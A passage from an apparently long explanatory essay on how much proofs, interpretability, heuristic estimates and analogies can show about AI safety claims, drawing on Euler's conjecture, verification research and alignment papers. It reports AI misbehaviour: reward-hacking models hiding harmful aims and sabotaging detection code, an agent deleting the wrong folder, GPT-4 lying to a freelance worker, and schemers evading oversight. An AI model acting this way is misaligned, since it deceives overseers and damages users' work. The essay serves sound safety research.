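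An analyst can avoid false precision by recording such results only as "at least 16 hours", but this makes the trend harder to fit. If one model had a true horizon of 20 hours and its successor had one of 80, both would receive the same entry. Treating those entries as exact would make progress appear to have stopped, and leaving them out would remove the newest models from the fit. A statistical method that treats them as lower bounds avoids both errors, though it cannot recover the difference between the two models. To measure that difference, METR would need longer tasks and would have to time people completing them.

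## Claims proved or checked only in special cases

A mathematician who cannot prove a general claim can often prove a restricted version and argue from that. For example, Leonhard Euler knew that two fourth powers never add up to a square, and so never to a fourth power. In 1772 he wrote in *Observations on two fourth powers* that this left hardly any doubt that three fourth powers could never add up to a fourth power either, although nobody had proved it.

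Euler's sum of powers conjecture says that a kth power is never the sum of fewer than k positive kth powers. This is true for cubes, since two positive cubes never add up to a cube, but false for fifth powers. Lander and Parkin (1966) reported in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers* that a direct computer search had found 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The case of fourth powers took longer to settle. According to MathWorld's *Diophantine Equation*, searches by 1967 had found no fourth power up to 220,000⁴ that is the sum of three others. Twenty years later, Noam Elkies used the geometry of curves to find three fourth powers that add up to 20,615,673⁴, and showed that there are infinitely many such cases. Roger Frye then found the smallest, which adds up to 422,481⁴, so the earlier searches had stopped just over halfway to 422,481.

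Euler's mistake suggests three questions to ask about any special case:

- Would the claim probably have failed in this case if it were false in general? There are far fewer pairs of fourth powers than triples, so pairs have fewer chances to hit another fourth power. The two-term case could easily hold while the three-term case failed.
- Does the proof use something peculiar to the case? The proof for cubes starts from the fact that a³ + b³ equals (a + b)(a² − ab + b²). If this product is a cube, its two factors must nearly be cubes themselves, and Euler used that to turn any solution into a smaller one. Positive whole numbers cannot go on shrinking, so there is no solution. With a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, one can factor d⁴ − c⁴, but the other side is then a⁴ + b⁴, which is not a perfect power, and the argument never gets started.
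- Did someone choose the case because it was easy? People prove what they can, and a case may be easy to prove for the very reason that the claim is true there. Euler also knew a nearby case that went the other way. In the same paper, he showed that A⁴ + B⁴ = C⁴ + D⁴ has infinitely many solutions.

### Proofs about small regions of inputs

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so we can prove things about it. Most of these proofs cover a small region of inputs. For example, a verifier (here, a program that searches for proofs) takes a picture the network labels correctly and tries to prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% would never alter the label.

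The simplest method carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one result from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges can conclude only that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This extra width grows from layer to layer. It never makes a proof wrong, but it often leaves the verifier unable to prove a true claim. The alternative is to check every possible combination of units being on or off, and a network with 300 units may have up to 2^300 combinations.

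Katz, Barrett and colleagues made this kind of case analysis much more efficient in *Reluplex* (2017). They applied it to 45 networks of 300 units each, built for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property they checked concerned the network's score for "no conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later tools handle far larger networks if the property is modest enough. In 2022, the annual competition for verification tools added an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be checked involved changes to the image, ranging from changes to a single pixel to tiny changes to every pixel.

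Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method works with networks of any size, because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the commonest label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the chance that a noisy copy gets the commonest label, and p_B the chance that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed answer then cannot change unless someone alters the picture by at least

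R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The formula measures the alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the picture. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

The theorem is exact, but testers have to estimate p_A from a sample. If all 100,000 noisy copies in a sample get the same label, testers can say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million copies, all with the same label, would extend the radius only to about 4.3σ. The guarantee therefore depends partly on a sample with no failures, the kind of result that the rule of three covers.

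Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022. A typical picture in these tests has about 150,000 values between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or all of them by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

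A proof that small pixel changes cannot fool a network on a given picture supports some broader claims more than others. Deliberate tampering with pixels fools ordinary networks very easily, so the proof rules out a likely failure on that picture. It provides little evidence about whether the network recognises a stop sign in heavy rain, because rain changes the picture far more than the proof allows for. For language models, it is hard even to define a small change, because adding the word "not" to an instruction barely alters the text but should make the model respond very differently.

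### Compact proofs for small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved claims about how very small models perform across all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the team could also test every one and compare the proven results with the models' actual performance.

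They first worked out how the models do the task. A component called an attention head assigns a weight to each of the four numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the output is usually the largest number.

This knowledge shortens the proof. Because the head produces a weighted mixture, the team could show that a model answers a sequence correctly if it answers certain simpler sequences correctly. These contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. The check then covers roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the weight hardly depends on which number comes last, and replace parts of the model with simple approximations. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its worst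 possible values.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how the weights depend on size | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the path that bypasses the head | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

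Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to rest on a fuller understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. They call this evidence suggestive. The table also shows that the guarantee weakened each time a proof was shortened.

The last row shows the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The approximation errors were small in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show why they don't. When the team approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In a model with a hundred layers, such errors could build up at many more points. Later studies have extended the method to other small models, but no published proof of this kind covers a language model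 in practical use.

### The gap between the specification and the goal

A proof concerns a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must do, which may differ from the property people want. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% on uniformly random inputs still allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. If a customer's data came mostly from the inputs the model gets wrong, the model would be nearly useless to them even though the theorem would still be true.

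Suppose a developer proves that the coding agent issues a deletion command only when the command names the temporary folder. In the July accidents, the model had tried to redirect the variable that stands for the home folder. A command that deletes whatever the variable points to can look correct and still delete the wrong folder. The developer would need a specification that restricts which files the agent can delete, overwrite or move, rather than one that restricts the text of its commands.

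*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The study is good evidence that verification works, and also that a system shouldn't be treated as verified just because one of its components is.

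### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to narrow the gap by proving claims about what an AI system does to the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

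Nobody can prove that the world model is correct. For the file-deletion claim, the model would have to describe the operating system, which people wrote and can inspect, but for "this system will not help to cause an epidemic", it would have to describe biology, laboratories and human behaviour. The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong. If the proof limits the first to one in a million and an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the upper limit on the chance of harm is still about 5%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it.

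Supporters accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that the model can include a range of possibilities wherever the science is uncertain, and the proof must then hold for all of them. People can also read and test a written world model piece by piece, which they cannot do with the weights of a large network. Operators can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simple, safe fallback when the two differ. If this caught nine in ten errors in time, the 5% in the example would fall to 0.5%.

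The reply is convincing for a system such as a power station controller, where engineers already trust the physics and a divergence from the model usually shows up before any damage. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a tested mathematical model of the people the assistant deals with, and the first sign of an error might be the harm itself. A proof about the assistant would move most of the doubt from the network to the world model, which helps only if the world model is easier to check.

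### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

Suppose an evaluator tests one of the small transformers on a thousand random inputs, and it finds the largest number every time. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate, but it doesn't show where errors might be. An evaluator who knows how the model works can work out where to look for them.

The model may fail on numbers that lie close together. If the input is 49, 49, 49 and 50, the head gives only about 53% of its weight to the 50, so small irregularities could change the answer. The model may also fail on very small numbers, because Gross and colleagues found that the copying step works reliably only for numbers above about 6. Sequences made up entirely of the seven smallest numbers account for about 1 in 7,000 inputs, so a thousand random tests would have an 87% chance of including none. An evaluator who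 had looked at the copying step would test those sequences first, and passing those tests would be much stronger evidence than passing random ones.

Knowing the mechanism also helps show whether a proof relies on something peculiar to its case. The team worked out their explanation on one model and then measured the same features in all 151. Someone with another model could make the same measurements instead of assuming that it works the same way because it was trained on the same task. Likewise, if a coding agent compares each path with the user's instruction, an evaluator can look for conditions in which the agent skips that comparison.

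### Heuristic arguments

Proofs fail on large networks mainly because they must allow for the worst way unknown errors could combine. In practice, errors often partly cancel. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether reasoning that assumes such cancellation could be made nearly as rigorous as proof. Their starting rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are related, and then to revise the estimate.

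Prime numbers illustrate both steps. Near N, about one number in ln N is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But if x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and similar dependencies raises the estimate by about 30% and leads to the Hardy–Littlewood formula. For x and x + 1, the first estimate is the same, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that such a reversal can't be predicted from the first estimate. That estimate accounts for uncertainty due to chance, but not for the risk that someone has overlooked a connection.

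They also give an example of a small logic circuit with three input bits. The output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. If every step were independent, each of these gates would be 1 with probability 3/8, and the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input and tend to be 1 together, which makes the output 0, so the true probability is only 2/8, or 25%. An estimator that tracks how often both gates are 1 at once would give the correct probability.

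The same reasoning shows how weak the evidence for Euler's conjecture was. There are about N³/6 ways to choose three numbers up to N, and near N⁴ only about one number in 4N³ is a fourth power. If sums of three fourth powers are themselves fourth powers only by chance, the expected number of counterexamples is about the same in every tenfold range of N. A fuller calculation, still ignoring divisibility by small primes, gives about 0.23 per tenfold range, or about 1.2 up to 220,000. A search that far would then find no counterexample about 29% of the time. Finding none therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of the conjecture, which is less than two bits of evidence.

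For two fourth powers, the expected number of hits is only about 0.15, so the case that Euler relied on would probably have held by chance alone. Proof of that case therefore favours his conjecture over chance by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For two cubes, the same calculation predicts infinitely many hits, but there are none, because a³ + b³ factorises and the calculation ignores this.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a formal method for such estimates should have, and knew of no method with all six. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) later continued the study of estimates for circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

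The most concrete progress has been on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any inputs. At each layer, the method calculates the averages of the units' activity, the correlations between units, and as many finer corrections as the computing budget allows, and ignores the rest. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for budgets spanning seven powers of ten, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

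The advantage of estimating from the weights over sampling grew as the event became rarer, which matters for failures too rare to show up in testing. A tester needs around 10 billion samples to measure a probability of 1 in 100 million to within about 10%, whereas an estimate from the weights doesn't require observing the failure.

But Wu and colleagues studied random, untrained networks, which are an easy case because training creates the kind of structure that makes a presumption of independence fail. Their theorem also assumes smoother units than those in the experiments, and the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and Hilton (2025) compared two ways of estimating the chance of a rare output in small trained language models, with plain sampling as a baseline. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity worked better than sampling, but searching for inputs likely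 to produce the output worked better still. For trained models, estimates based on the mechanism are promising but do not yet provide strong evidence.

### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, can provide evidence without a proof or a numerical estimate. In principle, it could help most with claims about hidden aims, because a model may behave the same whether or not it has one. To find out how well interpretability works, researchers need to test it on models whose hidden aims they already know.

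In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek the approval of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

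One of the successful teams' tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into features that people can try to label. But they also probed the model's behaviour and searched its training data, which included documents describing the errors it had learned to exploit. The experiment, in which the teams knew there was something to find, therefore shows the value of full access more clearly than the value of interpretability.

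As with failed attempts to draw out an ability, the value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit would have found an aim if there were one. Anthropic later had automated investigators audit the same model. A single investigator identified the aim 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many did so 42% of the time. Even if neither method ever raised a false alarm on an honest model, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 for the single investigator and 1.7 for the pooled system.

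*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on their own gave an automated investigator little help. Interpretability tools were sometimes useful, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its replies. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour, so a detection rate measured on one set of models may not hold for another. A separate question is how closely a deliberately trained model resembles one that went wrong by accident.

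Explanations of a model's internals can also fit every example that researchers examine but fail on others. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A common way to label part of a network is to collect the sentences that activate it most and see what they share. In BERT, an early language model, the sentences from one collection of texts that most activated a given part often had an obvious theme, but those from another collection had a different one. A label based on either collection was reasonable for those texts but did not describe what that part of the network did in general.

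In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built detectors for harmful requests from a few sparse-autoencoder features. These detectors could fit the training examples well, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than simpler detectors that used all of the network's activity. Anyone who judged the sparse-autoencoder detectors only on familiar examples would have trusted them too much.

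Intervening in the network is a stricter test than collecting examples. If a feature represents suspicion of being tested, suppressing it should change the behaviour that depends on that suspicion, as in Anthropic's experiment on evaluation awareness. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that an intervention can produce the predicted change for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

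An even stricter test of an explanation is how much it can help prove. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee. In the small transformers, the explanation did very well on the usual tests. Removing the parts of the attention step that it treats as unimportant left accuracy at 99.9%. Yet the best guarantee from the short proofs that relied on it most heavily was 70% accuracy. Some of the shortfall comes from details that the explanation omits, and some from pessimistic assumptions in the proof about how errors combine, but the guarantee alone does not show how much comes from each.

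## Arguing from analogy

A test or proof usually concerns the system the claim is about, or one built the same way. When no test or proof is available, people reason from something they understand better. A developer without a long record of AI agents working unsupervised may look at how human employees behave. A researcher who has never found a model with a hidden aim may give one a hidden aim and study the result.

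### Shared features and differences

An argument from analogy starts from features shared by two things, a source and a target, and concludes that the target probably also has a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

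The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed them into a theory of analogy in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the set of features we know the source and target share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that we don't know whether the target shares. If Earth is the source and Mars is the target, gravity belongs to the positive analogy, Mars's thin air to the negative, and life to the neutral.

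John Stuart Mill thought that two things that share nine of ten known properties have a 90% chance of sharing another. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that there is no natural way to count properties, and that the arguer chooses which ones to list. Many similarities are also irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of equal length to do so.

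A similarity can even weaken the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be life on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it is now more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so the comparison gives more support to life on ancient Mars than to life on Mars today.

### Why the features go together

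Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one. Paul Bartha proposed a broader test in 2010. Under his test, someone who offers an analogy should first state what connects the features in the source, whether a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. They should then give a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and check that nothing essential to it is missing there.

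For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. If a rectangle has sides a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and the area is ab. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the area is largest when the rectangle is a square. For a box with sides a, b and c, the surface area fixes ab + bc + ca. The product of those three terms is a²b²c², the square of the volume, so by the same rule the volume is largest when the terms are equal, which makes the box a cube. The many differences between boxes and rectangles don't affect the proof.

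Outside mathematics, some doubt about the connection usually remains. Let c be the probability that a common cause gives the source and target the same outcome, and let q be the share of things of this kind that have the feature. If there is no common cause, the target has the feature with probability q, whether or not the source has it. Learning that the source has the feature raises the target's probability from q to c + (1 − c)q, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1 + c/[(1 − c)q]. The table uses q = 30%.

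| Chance of a common cause | Probability that the target has the feature | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 1 |
| 10% | 37% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 65% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 93% | 31 |

Another similarity strengthens the argument only if it makes a common cause more likely.

According to *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018), most philosophers hold that an analogy can show only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. This is a sensible default when nobody can estimate c. A rise from 30% to 37% may justify an inexpensive experiment, but it would be a poor reason to release a model.

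### The extrapolator's circle

Estimating the chance of a common cause requires knowledge of the target, which we lack. Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To trust an inference from mice to people, a researcher must know that the relevant mechanism works the same way in people, but a researcher who knew that much about people might not need to study mice.

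Steel proposes comparing the source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on nuts and grain. It causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. It would be unethical to feed it to people to find out which animal they resemble, but toxicologists could compare how the livers of all three species process it. The liver turns aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, and mice neutralise this substance much faster than rats do. People resemble rats at that stage, so rats are the better guide.

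An evaluator could compare two coding agents in the same way. If the older agent asks before deleting files because its training rewarded asking, the evaluator could check whether the newer agent's training kept that reward. This takes far less work than testing every kind of deletion again, but it could mislead if the newer agent differs at a stage the evaluator did not think to check.

### Whether a stand-in can confirm anything

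This circularity is hardest to avoid when nobody can examine the target directly. Philosophers of physics have debated this problem for black holes. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off radiation, but it would be too faint to detect against the microwave background that fills space. William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that sound cannot travel upstream through a fluid that flows faster than sound, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations have the same form, so the fluid should give off faint sound radiation. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of this effect in an ultracold gas.

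Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that analogue experiments could help confirm Hawking's prediction. Physicists would need independent evidence that the medium's fine structure does not matter, and would have to find the effect in several media. Thébault, in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), argues that success across varied media could strengthen the confirmation very quickly.

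Crowther and colleagues reply that this argument begs the question. The experiments can show that anything the equations describe will radiate, but experiments on fluids cannot settle whether the equations describe real black holes, which is the point in doubt.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of this objection to accept. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the effect occurs regardless of a system's fine structure and, independently, a 50% chance that the equations describe black holes. If both are true, black holes radiate. Otherwise, there is a 20% chance that they do. The overall probability that black holes radiate is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%. If experiments raise the 60% to 90%, the overall probability rises to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 56%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Even if experiments raised the 60% to 100%, the overall probability would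 be only 60%.

The experiments therefore provide some support, contrary to what Crowther and colleagues conclude. But they cannot raise the 50%, and this limits how much support they can give. The possibility that a model behaves well only when tested limits ordinary evaluations in much the same way. Someone who saw no reason to believe that the equations describe black holes would replace the 50% with a figure near zero and learn almost nothing from the experiments.

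Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, also argue that the experiments can teach us something. They note that Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from its shadows before anyone had confirmed that light travels there as it does on Earth. In their view, the number of different media adds little by itself, and the support comes from physical similarities between the two systems. For example, a fluid stops behaving like a continuous substance at the scale of atoms, and physicists expect that space may do something similar at very small scales.

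### Human evolution and the goals of trained models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses human evolution to illustrate how training could produce a model with the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people care how common their genes become, and some choose not to have children. Training that rewards one outcome might likewise produce a model that aims at another.

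Few people dispute that human goals differ from what selection favoured. The premise that training shapes a neural network in the way that selection shaped people is weaker, and Quintin Pope rejected it in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Selection acted on genes, which set up the brain's ways of learning and its sources of reward, and people then formed their goals during their lives. Genes could not specify each of the brain's connections, because the human genome holds about 6 billion bits (3 billion letters) and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 per bit. AI training adjusts a network's connections directly, so Pope considers it closer to learning within a human lifetime than to evolution.

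Pope mainly argues against a further prediction, that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead while their good behaviour fails to keep up. He attributes the sudden leap in human abilities largely to culture, which let people pass on far more of what they had learned. Developers already train models on accumulated human writing, so they cannot get the same boost again.

Pope's objection weakens the analogy considerably, but selection and training are still alike in that neither can distinguish between two goals that have always led to the same rewarded behaviour. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level.

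That experiment is better evidence than human evolution that training can produce an unintended goal, because it involved a trained network. Neither shows how often this happens in large language models, because humans are a single case and the game was built so that the two goals would coincide.

### Employees and what oversight catches

Companies already let people with unknown motives work on important systems, and ordinary supervision seems to prevent most serious harm. Google DeepMind relied on a comparison between AI models and such employees when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. If only exceptionally stealthy employees could evade this supervision, an AI model under similar supervision would need to be equally stealthy to evade it.

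*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found no case studies or data behind the premise about employees and called it "an intuitive analogy". It also offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to be stealthy to cause large losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated loss of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

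The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a loss above $1 billion or heavy casualties. Both cases were accidents, so they can't tell us how often oversight stops deliberate sabotage. They do show that one routine change can cause enormous damage before anyone intervenes, and a saboteur might be able to make a similar change and call it a mistake.

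The comparison also assumes that oversight would work as well on AI models as on employees. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems can work faster, produce more than people can review, and make the same errors as each other. Suppose a harmful change gets through only if its author and two reviewers are all willing to allow it. Three different people, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing, would all allow it once in a million cases. Three copies of one model, with a 1% chance of a fault that makes every copy willing, would all allow it once in a hundred.

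Other differences make AI easier to oversee. A company can record everything a model does and put it through the same situation thousands of times, which it could not do with an employee. The analogy is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about what to monitor, but it cannot support a precise claim about how stealthy a model would have to be.

### Ape language and the reading of intentions

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Many people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace and colleagues later analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs from another chimpanzee, Nim, and found little evidence of grammar.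 Videos showed that Nim often copied signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same risks in AI research: too much reliance on anecdotes, a readiness to attribute human traits to AI systems, and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. An anecdote is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances it had to occur. If 1 in 1,000 of Nim's roughly 19,000 sign combinations had looked clever by accident, his teachers would have had about 19 impressive anecdotes.

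In a well-known story, GPT-4 told a worker on a freelance site that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the site and operated the browser for the model. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would have set out to deceive anyone without help.

The analogy with ape research passes Bartha's test better than the comparison with evolution, because the common cause is in the observers, who in both fields interpret behaviour that resembles their own and remember the striking cases. But AI researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and change one line of its instructions, as Hsu and Arnesen did when they varied the stated objective of a test. Ape researchers had no comparable control. The criticism therefore applies much more to isolated transcripts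 than to controlled experiments.

The failures of ape-language research are also not evidence that models lack hidden aims. The dispute over intentions may not matter for a claim about behaviour. For example, the claim that an agent deleted files is true even if the agent was imitating a schemer from a novel.

### Models deliberately trained to misbehave

Researchers often train a model to misbehave so they can study the result and test remedies. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies used in biology. Nappo and Cangiotti note that biologists can generalise from these animals largely because they assume that species have common ancestors. AI models often share network designs, training text and methods, which provides a similar basis for inference. But a fault that researchers introduce on purpose may differ from one that arises on its own.

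MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this difference in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, rewarding it for passing. They did not train it to lie about its aims or sabotage anyone's work.

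After the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the team asked about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the responses involved hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. When the team instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

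The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to attempt sabotage, but not how common such sabotage is. Even if every model that learned to cheat so thoroughly attempted sabotage at the same 12% rate, we would still need to know how often ordinary training produces that much cheating. If it did so in 5% of training runs, the average sabotage rate on this task would be 0.05 × 12%, or 0.6%; if it did so in half of them, the rate would be 6%. Because the team taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked, we cannot tell from their results which figure is closer.

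Whether a remedy that works in one case will work in another depends on how it works. Telling a model that it may cheat presumably helps because it stops the model from associating cheating with being bad in general, so it might do nothing for a hidden aim that arose in another way. The failure of chat-based safety training is a reason to worry about other models too, although a planted fault may be harder to remove than a natural one.

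Planted faults may also be easier to detect. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple detector could use a model's internal activity to identify when the model was about to act on a planted fault. The detector scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it separated such cases from others. The researchers cautioned that planting the fault may have made it unusually easy to detect.

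### Testing safety methods on varied problems

Researchers can ask whether their methods for making models safe work on similar problems with known answers, rather than whether a particular model is safe. Aerospace engineers do something like this when they test rocket parts in vacuum chambers and on vibrating rigs before a launch.

Suppose developers want to know whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions nobody can check. They could train a model to be honest on questions a ten-year-old can answer, then test it on questions that require a doctorate. Experts know the answers to the harder questions, so they can grade the result. The earlier experiment in which teams searched a model for a planted aim serves the same purpose for methods of detecting hidden aims.

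A stand-in problem is useful only if a method cannot solve it with a shortcut that would fail on the real problem. In one competition to find planted triggers, some methods succeeded by searching for very simple patterns, because most of the triggers were simple. A real hidden aim might not have a simple trigger, so those methods' scores are weak evidence of whether they would find such an aim.

The stand-ins should therefore differ from one another in every respect that is supposed not to matter. Similar stand-ins can provide less evidence than their number suggests, as the earlier formula for correlated prompts shows. If a method's results on any two of 20 stand-in problems have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of problems is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about two. And if all the stand-ins share a helpful feature that the real problem lacks, success on even a large number of them could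 be a poor guide to success on the real problem.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisors. GPT-4, trained on the weak model's answers, usually became more accurate than its supervisor, though less accurate than when it learned from correct answers. But in predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between these two levels. It did much better on standard language tasks, so a developer who tried only those would have been too optimistic.

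### What makes an analogy stronger

Direct evidence of a common cause justifies more confidence in an analogy. With model organisms, a researcher could look for the suspected cause in ordinary training, for example by counting how often models learn to cheat without being shown how.

Before drawing a conclusion from an analogy, it also helps to write down what each part of it represents and which differences would defeat the argument. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* describes a parable in which alchemists try to make gold even though a king will kill their village if they fail. According to the post, Yudkowsky and Soares, who told the story in their book about AI risk, meant the gold to represent a safe AI. The post's author had taken it to represent superhuman AI itself and concluded that such AI was impossible. The story fits both readings, so it isn't evidence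 for either.

Burns and colleagues, by contrast, listed two important differences between their experiment and the future problem. A highly capable model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of its weak supervisor. GPT-4 was also trained on much human text relevant to its tasks, and there may be no such text for tasks beyond human ability. Other researchers can now design experiments that reduce each difference and see whether the result changes.

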